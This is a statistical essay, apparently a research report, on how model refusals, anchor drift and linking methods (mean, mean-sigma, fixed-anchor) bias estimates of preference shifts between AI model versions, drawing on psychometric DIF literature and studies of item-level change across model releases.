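Statisticians classify missing data by why the answers are missing. Answers are missing completely at random when the cause has nothing to do with the question or the answer, as with a server timeout. They are missing at random when the cause depends only on things the analyst has recorded, such as the pair, the order and the version. They are missing not at random when, even for a given pair, order and version, the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been.

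Dropping refusals doesn't distort the estimate in the first two cases, provided the choice model is right. If the new version refused 45% of the time whichever option it would have chosen, the analyst would see 38.5 rifles and 16.5 kayaks per 100 prompts, and 38.5/55 is 70%. The estimate would be less precise, because having eleven answers instead of twenty makes the standard error about 1.35 times as large. Half-scoring does worse here, giving 61%, a false fall of 0.40 logits.

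A filter that reads only the prompt would produce refusals of this harmless kind, because it acts before the model chooses. Refusals that come from the model's own training are more likely to depend on the choice. A model trained not to endorse weapons should be much more likely to refuse when it would otherwise name the rifle than when it would name the kayak. So the answers lost to refusals on sensitive anchors are usually missing not at random.

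The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody observes the answer a model would have given if it hadn't refused. In human testing, *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* describes omitted questions as usually "nonignorable", meaning that an analysis can't safely ignore why they are missing. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused unevenly across demographic groups, and argues that a bias score misses this if the analyst filters out refusals first. The uneven refusals show that refusal depends on the prompt's content, but not that it depends on the answer the model would have given.

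*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals alongside slow connections and rate limits as causes of data missing completely at random. This is hard to accept for anchors, since a model is more likely to refuse an item about rifles than one about kayaks, while a rate limit affects both equally. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence* (2025) assumes that responses are missing at random, but proposes a sensitivity analysis for violations. That seems a better starting point, although the analyst must still judge how large a violation is plausible.

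### Bounds that assume nothing about refusals

Instead of guessing what the refusals replaced, the analyst can calculate the two extremes. If every refusal replaced a kayak answer, the true rate for the rifle is 28%, and if every refusal replaced a rifle answer, it is 28 + 45 = 73%. In logits, the range is −0.94 to +0.99. The old version was at 0.85, so the change is between −1.79 and +0.15. These responses are therefore consistent with a large fall, no change or a slight rise.

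For an anchor compared with many opponents, the analyst can fit the utilities twice, counting all of the anchor's refused comparisons first as losses and then as wins. The two fits give lower and upper bounds on the anchor's utility, which are narrow when refusals are rare and useless when the model always refuses. The bounds leave out sampling error, which can matter more than the refusals. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used similar bounds to compare how well models predicted people's answers under different conditions. The bounds excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons, but in only 102 after the researchers accounted for uncertainty from which people were sampled.

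Reasonable scoring rules can agree because they make similar mistakes, so agreement between them is limited evidence that the estimate is right. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which studied how a stated ideology affects models' answers, reports a worst-case range of −0.045 to 1.146 for the effect in Claude Haiku 5.5. Coding missing answers as neutral gave 0.551 and retrying gave 0.472, which the paper treats as signs of robustness. These results are some reassurance, but in the rifle example dropping, retrying and half-scoring all give about 51%, and the true figure is 70%.

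### Refusal as a third outcome

Statisticians have long extended Bradley-Terry to allow ties, so it might seem natural to treat refusals as ties. One standard version, which *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies to human judgments, makes an option win only if it clears a threshold δ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (u_i − u_j)))

The remaining probability goes to ties, which are most likely when the utilities are equal. Fitting the model to the rifle and kayak alone gives a gap of about 0.03 logits and a δ of 0.97. The 45 refusals count as evidence that the two options are nearly equal, so the rifle again appears to fall by about 0.82. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that researchers developed tie models for cases where ties are a minority outcome between nearly equal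 players.

A nominal response model is more flexible because it gives refusal its own score. For each pair, the probabilities of choosing i, choosing j and refusing are proportional to exp(u_i), exp(u_j) and exp(w_ij), where w_ij measures the tendency to refuse that pair. This is useful for reporting refusals separately from preferences. But the odds of i against j are exp(u_i − u_j) whatever the refusal score, so if each pair has its own w_ij, the estimated utilities are the same as when refusals are dropped. A two-step model, which estimates the probability of an answer and then applies Bradley-Terry to the choices made, has the same limitation if the steps are independent.

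To correct the bias, the refusal step has to depend on the would-be choice. Dittrich, Francis and colleagues (2012), in *Missing observations in paired comparison data*, combine Bradley-Terry for the choices with a second model for which answers are missing, and consider both data missing completely at random and data missing not at random. A simple version for refusals uses p_ij for the probability that the model would choose i over j, and ρ_i for the probability that it refuses when it would have chosen i:

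P(answers i) = p_ij (1 − ρ_i)

P(answers j) = (1 − p_ij)(1 − ρ_j)

P(refuses) = p_ij ρ_i + (1 − p_ij) ρ_j

One pair can't determine both the true rate and the refusal probabilities. The rifle and kayak results fit a true rate of 70% with refusal probabilities of 60% for the rifle and 10% for the kayak, but they fit equally well with a true rate of 51% and a refusal probability of 45% for both. A second opponent can help if it has a different utility. If the model would choose the rifle over a horse only 30% of the time, and the horse has the same refusal probability as the kayak, 100 prompts produce 12 rifles, 63 horses and 25 refusals.

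If the kayak and the horse have the same refusal probability, the analyst can solve for it and for the rifle's. Let x be 1/(1 − ρ) for the rifle, where ρ is the refusal probability, and let y be the same quantity for the kayak and the horse. The choices the model would have made without refusals must add up to 100 in each pair, so 28x + 27y = 100 and 12x + 63y = 100. The solution is x = 2.5 and y ≈ 1.11, so the refusal probabilities are 60% for the rifle and 10% for the other two. Without refusals, the model would therefore have chosen the rifle over the kayak 28 × 2.5 = 70 times, as it did before the update.

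The information comes from the drop in the refusal rate from 45% against the kayak to 25% against the horse. If the rifle's presence alone caused the refusals, the rate would be the same against both. An analyst using this model therefore needs opponents with widely spread utilities and enough repeated prompts to measure each refusal rate well. The adaptive sampling of Mazeika and colleagues makes this harder because it favours pairs with similar utilities.

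The model also assumes that ρ for the rifle is the same against every opponent. If something specific to the rifle and the horse raised that pair's refusal rate from 25% to 35%, whichever item would have been chosen, the same calculation would put the rifle's rate against the kayak at 62%. The analyst would report a fall of 0.36 logits that did not happen. Refusals might also be more common when a choice is close, which would be another reason for refusal rates to differ between opponents.

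Statistical models of this kind for human tests can draw on many people who differ in both ability and how often they skip questions, while a single AI model version provides only repeated choices. Even for human tests, the gain can be small. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* found in simulations that ignoring missing answers gave only slightly more biased estimates than modelling them. But the model detected that the missing answers were nonignorable in every simulated condition, so fitting such a model may provide a useful warning even when its correction is uncertain.

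No response model can make an anchor useful for linking the two versions if the AI model refuses every comparison the anchor would have won. Dropping the refusals leaves only losses. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that this is one of the patterns for which the fitted win probability goes to 0. The anchor's utility then has no finite estimate unless the analyst adds a penalty, which largely determines the result.

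## How undetected drift biases the estimated preference shift

Even an analyst who scores refusals sensibly may link two model versions through anchors that have drifted. The resulting error in a target's estimated shift depends on the linking method. For the simplest method, which lines up the anchors' averages, a few lines of algebra give the exact error.

### Mean linking passes on the average drift

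Suppose anchor k has utility a_k in the old version and the update changes it by d_k. The target's utility starts at t and changes by s. The origin of the new version's fit is arbitrary, so the fit adds an unknown constant c to every utility. It therefore puts anchor k at a_k + d_k + c and the target at t + s + c.

Mean linking tries to remove c by comparing the anchors' averages. Write ā for their average utility in the old version and d̄ for their average drift. The anchors average ā in the old fit and ā + d̄ + c in the new one, so the analyst subtracts the difference, d̄ + c, from every new utility. That puts the target at t + s − d̄, and

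estimated shift = s − d̄

The arbitrary constant cancels, but the estimate now includes the anchors' average drift with its sign reversed. In the example with ten anchors, two fell by 3 logits, so d̄ is −0.6 and every unchanged target appears to rise by 0.6. The target at +0.5 is now estimated at +1.1, and its predicted chance of beating an option at the old anchor average rises from 62% to 75%. The target would still win only 62% of the time against an option that had really stayed at 0.

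Linking also distorts the apparent changes in the anchors. The eight stable anchors appear to rise by 0.6, and the other two appear to fall by 2.4 instead of 3. Mean linking forces these changes to average zero, so a zero average is not evidence that the anchors were stable.

The same error can reverse a real shift or hide it. A target that truly fell by 0.4 would appear to rise by 0.2. If the target were itself a weapon and fell by 3 along with all ten anchors, the analyst would report no change.

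When m of n anchors drift by the same amount d, the average drift is md/n, so using more anchors doesn't reduce it if the same proportion drifts. Asking each question more often doesn't reduce it either, and only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

*Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift* (Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil, 2026) simulated two 40-question human tests linked through eight anchors, and made one or two of the anchors harder by 0.25 or 0.5 standard deviations of ability. Drift alone made the linking more variable but produced no meaningful bias. This result may understate the bias from larger drift, because the average drift across the anchors was at most 2 × 0.5/8, or 0.125. If two of eight anchors fell by 3, the average would be 0.75. When the simulation combined drift with missing answers that were more common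 among weaker pupils, the error was larger than the sum of the two separate errors. An update that makes a model refuse more could well cause both drift and missing answers.

Rupp and Zumbo (2003), in *Which Model is Best*, are similarly relaxed about drift. They calculate how much a pupil's chance of a correct answer changes when a question's difficulty moves by τ, which in the Rasch model is

Δ = P(θ − b) − P(θ − b − τ), with P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

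Drifts of 0.2 to 0.8 have been judged to have a minor effect in most practical circumstances. A pupil's score adds up many questions, so one drifted question has little influence on it. But a preference study may report on one option at a time, and then an error in that option's utility affects the reported result in full.

The formula is still useful for converting a linking error into a change in probability. An error of 0.6 logits changes the target's predicted win rate by 13 percentage points in the example above. Against an opponent 3 logits weaker, the same error changes it only from 95% to 97%.

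### Holding anchors at their old values

Some analysts fix each anchor at its old utility instead of refitting it. They estimate only the target's utility, using the new version's choices between the target and the anchors. The corresponding method in educational testing is fixed item parameter calibration. If the target was compared with every anchor equally often, its estimated utility is the value at which its predicted number of wins equals the observed number.

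Suppose three anchors have utilities of −1, 0 and +1, and a target has a utility of 0. The target doesn't move, but the third anchor falls by 3, to −2. The target now beats the three anchors 73%, 50% and 88% of the time, so it averages 2.11 wins when it faces each anchor once. With the anchors fixed at −1, 0 and +1, a target needs a utility of 1.0 to win that often, so the analyst reports a rise of 1.0. Mean linking also gives 1.0, but only because the anchors' new utilities happen to be the old set shifted down by one logit (−2, −1 and 0).

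For most other drifts the two methods disagree.

| True change in the third anchor | Error in the target, mean linking | Error in the target, fixed anchors |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| −3 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| −5 | +1.67 | +1.19 |
| −10 | +3.33 | +1.22 |
| +3 | −1.00 | −0.39 |

Fixed anchors limit the bias from drift because a choice probability must stay between 0 and 100%. Once the third anchor has fallen to −2, the target beats it 88% of the time, so a further fall can add at most 12 percentage points. Mean linking uses the anchor's fitted utility, which has no such limit. A rise causes less bias than a fall here because the third anchor was already beating the target 73% of the time and could gain only 27 points. In the ten-anchor example, if all ten had been at 0 before the update, fixed anchors would put the target at +0.81, an error of 0.31 instead of 0.6.

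A fall of something like 10 logits happens whenever a new version never picks an anchor. The penalty on large utilities then largely determines the anchor's estimate, and under mean linking the penalty also affects the estimated shift of every target.

A drawback of fixed anchors is that the error varies by target. If the researcher compared each target only with the anchors, then after the 10-logit fall an unchanged target at −2 appears to rise by 1.82 and one at +2 by only 1.11, which shrinks the gap between them from 4 to 3.3. Mean linking would have moved both by 3.33 and left the gap unchanged.

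Even drifts that average out to zero cause some bias. *Bias and Linking Error in Fixed Item Parameter Calibration* (Robitzsch, 2024) derives this bias for the two-parameter model, which extends the Rasch model by letting questions differ in discrimination, or how sharply they separate strong pupils from weak ones. The derivation assumes that each question's difficulty drifts at random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The bias in the group's estimated mean and standard deviation grows with τ² and doesn't shrink as the test gets longer. The variance of the estimates is proportional to τ² divided by the number of questions, so a longer test does reduce it.

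The bias is small. In Robitzsch's simulation with 15 questions, a drift of τ = 0.6 and unlimited pupils, the estimated mean was too low by 0.022 and the estimated standard deviation by 0.041. The typical total error in the mean was 0.161, so nearly all of it came from the particular drifts that occurred in each test. This component, the link error, matters more for long series of versions. Robitzsch attributes the bias to misfit, in which a question that has drifted from its fixed difficulty looks less discriminating than it is, and this lowers the estimated spread of ability.

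He found in earlier work that two other common methods, Haebara and Stocking–Lord linking, have the same weakness. He recommends mean–geometric mean linking, which works directly on the separately estimated item parameters and is typically unbiased when drifts are random. Only its method for setting the origin, which uses the average difficulty as mean linking does, applies to preferences. It sets the unit from the questions' discriminations, which a Bradley-Terry fit doesn't estimate.

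These results apply when drifts in opposite directions cancel out. An update that makes a model avoid weapons shifts the affected anchors in the same direction, so the table above gives a better idea of the error to expect than Robitzsch's 0.02.

### When the unit changes as well

So far both versions have been equally decisive. Suppose instead that the new version is D times as decisive as the old one, so that every gap in its fit is D times as large, and the analyst still corrects only the origin. The same algebra then gives

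estimated shift = D(s − d̄) + (D − 1)(t − ā)

The second term remains even if no anchor drifted and the target didn't move. With D at 1.5, an option 1.0 above the anchor average ends up 1.5 above it, so it appears to rise by 0.5 although the ranking hasn't changed. If popular options all seem to have gained and unpopular ones to have lost, a change of unit is a good first guess.

Both errors can occur together. If the new version in the ten-anchor example were also 1.5 times as decisive, the unchanged target at +0.5 would appear to rise by 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.15 logits. Most of that comes from the two drifting anchors. The unit error is small for targets that start close to the anchor average, so it helps to choose anchors with utilities on both sides of the targets.

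The usual correction is the mean and sigma method, which *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes as a popular form of linear linking. It matches the anchors' standard deviation as well as their mean:

A = SD(old anchors) / SD(new anchors)

B = mean(old anchors) − A × mean(new anchors)

linked utility = A × new utility + B

If no anchor has drifted and the new version is 1.5 times as decisive, A is 1/1.5 and the formula undoes the change exactly.

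But drift also changes the standard deviation of the anchors, and the method can't distinguish that from a change in decisiveness. Suppose the anchors are again at −1, 0 and +1, decisiveness doesn't change, and the third anchor falls by 1.5 to −0.5. This halves the anchors' standard deviation, so A is 2 and B is 1. Unchanged targets at −1, 0 and +1 are then placed at −1, 1 and 3, whereas mean linking would have raised all three by 0.5.

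In larger anchor sets the distortion is milder but harder to spot. Suppose the ten anchors have a standard deviation of 1 in the old version, and two that start at the average later fall by 3. The standard deviation rises to 1.56, so A is 0.64. The target at +0.5 then appears to rise by only 0.20, which could mislead an analyst into thinking that mean and sigma linking has mostly fixed the problem. An unchanged target at −2 appears to rise by 1.10, and one at +2 appears to fall by 0.34. Part of the origin error therefore looks like an overall weakening of the model's preferences, which did not happen.

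Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil give this sensitivity to drift as a reason for using Stocking–Lord linking, which matches the predicted scores on the whole set of anchors. Neither simple method is safe in general for preferences. Mean linking goes wrong when decisiveness changes, while mean and sigma linking goes wrong when an anchor moves far enough to alter the spread. Running both takes little extra work, and if they disagree noticeably, at least one of these changes has probably happened, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

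### Which drifts cancel, and which conclusions survive

Under mean linking, drifts cancel whenever they add up to zero. If one of the ten anchors rises by 3 and another falls by 3, the average drift is zero and so is the error.

The other methods don't have this property. With mean and sigma linking, if both anchors started at the average of a set with standard deviation 1, the new standard deviation is 1.67 and an unchanged target at +2 appears to fall by 0.8. With all ten anchors fixed at 0, the target at +0.5 is estimated about 0.08 too low, because the rising anchor gains more wins against it than the falling anchor can lose.

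Anchor drifts can plausibly cancel out when each anchor drifts for its own reasons. If the drifts are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 logit, their average will typically be off by about 0.3 logits with ten anchors and 0.1 with a hundred. But Weidener and colleagues found one-way changes in refusals, so cancellation can't be relied on. If successive updates push the anchors in the same direction, the bias would also add up across versions.

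Some conclusions hold up however badly the anchors have drifted. Under mean linking with equal decisiveness, every target has the same error, so the error drops out of any comparison between two targets:

(s_i − d̄) − (s_j − d̄) = s_i − s_j

Suppose a concert ticket truly gained 1 logit in the update and a desk lamp stayed where it was. If two of the ten anchors drifted down by 3 logits, the analyst estimates shifts of 1.6 for the ticket and 0.6 for the lamp. The analyst would be right to conclude that the ticket gained 1 logit relative to the lamp, but wrong to conclude that the lamp became more attractive. Any count of how many options rose, or any average shift across the targets, would also be wrong. People usually want to make these absolute claims about an update, such as that the model now cares more about privacy.

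A change of unit weakens even the comparison between targets. If the lamp is at −1 and the ticket at +1, neither moves, and the new version is 1.5 times as decisive, then the ticket appears to gain a full logit on the lamp. The order of the options within each version is still correct. Ratios of gaps also survive, as Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, show for the two-parameter model. With both origin and unit unknown, they argue, the data determine only quantities such as

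(u_i − u_j) / (u_A − u_B)

where A and B are two reference items with different utilities. If the gap between the ticket and the lamp was twice the gap between a kayak and a guitar in the old version and is three times as large in the new one, something among those four options has changed, whatever the linking. This is a much weaker statement than most preference studies aim for.

### What the choices cannot reveal

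All these error formulas contain d̄, but it can't be estimated from the choices and subtracted. A choice between the target and anchor k in the new version depends on (t + s) − (a_k + d_k), and a choice between two anchors depends on the difference between their utilities. If every anchor's drift increases by a constant κ, the gaps between anchors stay the same and every target falls by κ relative to them. Shifting every target by −κ and leaving the anchors alone has the same effect on every choice. So the data are the same whether ten anchors all fell by 0.6 or the target rose by 0.6, and a larger sample or better choice model can't separate the two cases.

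Psychometricians have known for decades that the same problem arises in human tests, where the constant can shift between the questions' DIF effects and the group's average ability. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) illustrates this with five questions whose true DIF effects in one group are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the analyst mistakenly uses the fifth question as the anchor, the estimated effects become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 logits higher than it is. The three questions without DIF now appear to have it, while the question with the most DIF appears to have none. Both sets of values predict the same distribution of responses, so a test of model fit would not favour either.

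The choice of anchor can also change practical decisions. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, give an invented example in which final-year primary pupils and first-year secondary pupils answer the same three arithmetic questions. Question 1, a plain subtraction, is 0.5 logits easier than question 2 for one group and 1.0 harder for the other. The difference in difficulty between questions 2 and 3 is the same in both groups. An analyst relying only on the statistics would use questions 2 and 3 as the anchors, since they are the largest set whose relative difficulty agrees across groups. The content experts in the example prefer question 1 because it is the only one that both groups should find easy, while question 2 depends on order-of-operations rules that confuse some primary pupils. The two analyses fit the data equally well. With the same pass mark, half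 of the second group passes when questions 2 and 3 are the anchors, and about 10% passes when question 1 is the anchor.

Bechger and Maris conclude that DIF is a property of pairs of items, so it is a mistake to ask whether a single item has it. Frederic Lord's widely used test subtracts an item's estimated difficulty in one group from its estimated difficulty in the other and divides the difference by its standard error. But each difficulty is estimated relative to a reference item, so the test compares the studied item with the reference. The reference itself can never fail, and choosing a different one changes which items do. The gap in difficulty between two items doesn't depend on the reference, so the analyst can use the data to test whether that gap has changed.

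Bechger and Maris's reanalysis of a six-question test taken by 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers shows that removing flagged questions can change which others are flagged. Three standard methods flagged questions 14, 16, 22 and 24 as functioning differently for students from vocational and secondary education. After Bechger and Maris removed 14 and 16, all three methods stopped flagging 22 and 24 and flagged question 3 instead. Comparing the questions in pairs explains the change. They seem to form three clusters within which differences in difficulty are the same for both groups: question 3 alone, questions 14 and 16, and questions 20, 22 and 24. Removing 14 and 16 changed the average to which the methods compared the remaining questions.

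The ten-anchor example has two clusters. One contains the eight stable anchors and the target, and the other contains the two anchors that fell. The choices show only that the clusters moved 3 logits apart. A researcher could report just this relative movement, giving the target's shift as 0 relative to the first cluster and +3 relative to the second. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen suggest something similar for tests, with a separate scale for each cluster.

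### Assuming that most anchors are stable

Analysts usually get a single answer by assuming that the drifting items are a minority. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, make this assumption precise by defining the true solution as the one with the fewest non-zero DIF effects among all those that fit the data equally well. This solution is unique if fewer than half the items have drifted. Any other origin would give every stable item a non-zero effect, and because stable items are the majority, this would add more non-zero effects than it could remove. Methods based on medians rely on a related assumption about where the middle of the drifts lies.

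A stable majority of anchors is sufficient for the rule to work, but not necessary. Suppose six of ten anchors drift, each by a different amount. The four stable anchors are still the largest group that agrees, so the rule identifies them correctly. But if all six fall by 3 logits, the rule treats those six as stable and estimates that the other four and the target rose by 3. This second case is more worrying for AI models because one round of safety training could move every anchor on a topic by a similar amount.

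Chen and colleagues defend the assumption on practical grounds. Test developers use DIF analysis to find a few bad questions, which experts then revise or drop, and this is workable only if most questions are sound. That fairly describes a mature exam programme, where people have spent years weeding out bad questions, but it isn't evidence about preference anchors, which nobody has screened this way. The assumption can fail even in testing. Bechger and Maris compared 12-year-olds who took a 15-question reasoning test on a computer with others who took it on paper, and found what looked like three clusters of seven, five and three questions, none of them a majority. They identified the clusters by eye and warn against testing them on the same data, so the exact grouping is uncertain, but a single stable core with a few outliers would be a poor description of this test.

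Bechger and Maris call the minority rule an opinion that evidence can't prove right or wrong. They also report their colleague Norman Verhelst's objection that questions which show DIF in a test where they are the minority might not show it in a test where they are the majority. The same problem would arise with forced choices. Under the rule, if a set has two weapons and eight household goods, an update that makes the model avoid weapons would look like a fall in its preference for weapons. If the set has eight weapons and two household goods, the same update would look like a rise in its preference for household goods, even though only the researcher's choice of items differs.

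Counting anchors is therefore a weak argument by itself. A better one looks at what the anchors have in common. Safety training that covered weapons would be enough to make the two weapons fall together. For a kayak, a desk lamp, a concert ticket and five other unrelated options all to rise by the same 3 logits, something would have to affect each of them equally and leave the weapons out, and it is hard to think of such a cause. This reasoning would still favour the household goods if they were outnumbered. However, it requires some knowledge of the update and the options, and it helps much less when the anchors that moved have no obvious topic in common.

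## How much items have been found to move between model versions

Nobody seems to have established whether most anchor items that measure preferences stay stable through an update. The closest measurements come from ability tests, where researchers can give an old and a new version the same questions and count the correct answers. Some evidence also comes from safety benchmarks, political questions, and studies that compare model families or languages instead of versions.

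### Average scores hide movement in both directions

*AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 26 questions about reading physics graphs. The average share of correct answers rose from 43% for GPT-4 to 84% for GPT-5, and on question 24 the share rose from 1.6% to 100%. But on question 14 it fell from 81.6% to 40%, a drop of 1.9 logits, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answer choices. An analyst who linked the two versions through question 14 alone would conclude that GPT-5 was 1.9 logits worse at reading physics graphs.

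A question's score can change without DIF, since the AI model's general ability may have changed. In the Rasch model, a change in ability moves the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. If some questions become easier for the new version and others become harder, ability can't explain both, and at least one of the two groups must have DIF. Studies that report only raw score changes can therefore still provide a minimum DIF rate.

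The best data of this kind come from *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, in which Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items, running each item fifty times per model. The items came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions). They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

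| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
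| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

A total of between 12% and 24% of items changed in each comparison. The smaller of the two shares in each row is the minimum DIF rate, which ranges from 4.4% to 10.7%. The true rate is probably closer to the total, because average scores moved by only a few points and a small change in ability can't produce many item changes of 20 points or more.

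The other items cannot all be called stable. Xu and Wu showed that 54% to 80% of items had moved by less than 20 points, but the remaining 8% to 25% were too uncertain to classify. Even the first group could include drift that matters for linking, since an 18-point move, from 41% to 59%, is 0.73 logits.

Some of the changes in the first update must have reversed in the second. On Omni-MATH, 23% of items changed in the first update and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between the first version, GPT-5.4, and the third, GPT-5.6 Sol. An anchor that looks stable between a first and third version may therefore have been unusable in the second.

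Part of the movement came from the response format. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that forgives surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 under loose scoring, so almost all of the decline came from surface formatting. Xu and Wu reasonably count this as a real failure when software has to parse the output, but in a preference study it would be a flaw in the measurement.

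These rates are probably higher than they would be for randomly selected test questions. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks and kept only those on which at least 35% of sampled items had a success rate between 10% and 90% for one or more of the models. Several widely used tests failed this screening because the models got nearly every item either right every time or wrong every time.

### How much of the movement is sampling noise

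Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, studied the same issue with smaller open models and fewer answers per question. He asked each model 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ten times each. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and 3. Although these gains were small, he reports that results changed reliably on 21% of questions for Llama (11.0% improved and 10.3% deteriorated) and 28% for Qwen (15.3% improved and 12.7% deteriorated).

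Cacioli excluded more than half the questions for each model, 1,048 for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen, because their accuracy was exactly 0% or 100% in both versions and so could not show any change. Of the 652 questions left for Qwen, 86% changed. For Llama's remaining 952, the paper gives conflicting counts of changed questions, 426 (45%) and 591 (62%). The first count matches the 21% for the full test, and the second would raise it to 30%.

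The excluded questions may have moved too. If a question's success rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, it has moved by about 4 logits, but the new version still has about a 60% chance of failing it on all ten attempts. Similarly, if a model nearly always picks or nearly always rejects an anchor, ten identical answers from each version are weak evidence that the anchor's utility stayed the same.

Cacioli's test flags questions of middling difficulty too readily. The test comes from clinical psychology, where it identifies patients who have changed by more than measurement error. It uses one average error for all questions, and that average is low because so many questions always get the same result. With ten answers per version, the test flags any question whose accuracy moves by 20 points or more. A question that a model gets right half the time would show a difference that large about 50% of the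 time even if nothing had changed. Cacioli acknowledges the single error figure as a limitation. He reports that estimating the error separately by difficulty flagged even more questions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

A stricter cutoff of 40 points gives a safer count, because noise alone would move at most 12% of unchanged questions that far. Of the flagged questions, 70.7% for Llama and 84.3% for Qwen moved by at least 40 points. These are about 300 questions for Llama and 470 for Qwen, or 15% and 24% of the full test. Xu and Wu found 12% to 24% with a more careful method, so the general size of the effect seems fairly secure.

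Both studies also shuffled the version labels to see how much change would appear by chance. Xu and Wu pooled the hundred answers to each item, randomly reassigned them to versions and reran their whole analysis, repeating this 1,000 times. In every comparison, no items seemed to change in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Cacioli's check is harder to interpret. For Llama, the observed 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled data, which was 229. For Qwen, the 306 improvements exceeded the threshold of 299, but the 254 deteriorations did not. Tossing a coin for the direction of each change would give almost exactly these thresholds if there were 426 changes for Llama and 560 for Qwen. This suggests that the shuffling swapped each question's ten answers between versions as a block, which can reverse a change but can't make it smaller. If so,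 the check tests only whether one direction outnumbers the other, and Qwen's deteriorations could all be real despite failing it. The Llama result also looks unreliable, because the 321 and 270 belong to the larger count of 591 changes, while the threshold fits the smaller count of 426. The percentages for the full test imply about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below 229.

Comparing one answer from each version is much less informative. When Xu and Wu drew a single answer per model for each item, they saw 396 flips between right and wrong across all nine comparisons. Only 207 of these matched a reliable change in the same direction, and more than half of the 457 reliable changes had no matching flip.

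### Whether related items move together

Drifts in the same direction don't cancel under mean linking, so it matters whether related items move together. In ability tests, a question's subject seems to predict its movement only weakly. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 declined in physics but improved in economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 declined only in law. These differences were statistically clear but small. Among questions he could analyse in both families, the correlation between their changes was 0.11, so a question's change in Llama barely predicted its change in Qwen.

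Items on safety tests may move together between model versions. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared trust-benchmark scores across 40 steps between adjacent generations of open-source chat models. The average step changed a benchmark's score by 8.0 percentage points in either direction, and 47.5% of the steps made it worse. Sampling noise alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points, though that figure is rough because it ignores the reuse of the same items across versions. Scores for whole benchmarks don't show which items moved, but independent movements largely cancel in an average over many items, so many items probably moved together. Developers want a safety benchmark to measure that shared movement, but in a set of anchors on safety-related topics it would add directly to the linking error.

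The refusals in RefusalBench fit this pattern, since they clustered by subject and only increased between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It seems reasonable to expect anchors near a safety boundary to move as a group and anchors on neutral subjects to move more independently, but no single study has compared the two.

### Model families, people and languages

DIF studies of AI models usually compare groups other than versions. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for ability-test items that favour one model family, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, over another at equal ability. They split the models in half by the account that had uploaded them, identified the 50% of items with the least DIF in one half, and used only those items to rank the models in the other half.

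Ranking models on the low-DIF items alone barely changed the overall order, and the rank correlation with the full-benchmark rankings was between 0.90 and 0.95 on all five benchmarks. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places. Random subsets of items matched for length, topic and easiness reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the low-DIF items did no worse than random ones. The excess over random subsets was 17 to 29 percentage points in the main analysis, but 8 to 23 with another statistical adjustment for ability.

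This matters when comparing versions because successive releases often differ only slightly, and small differences depend on the choice of items. A large preference shift should be less vulnerable. The item effects also partly replicated. Of the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, when two language models labelled 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls by content, none of the ten main content categories reliably distinguished the two groups, so reading the items would not have been enough to find the high-DIF ones.

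Zheng and Yang also cite a study that is more directly about model versions. *Benchmark drift* (2026), a Stanford course project by Keao Xu, examines how stable item parameters are across model generations and families. They say it adjusts only partly for ability and does not validate its results on held-out models.

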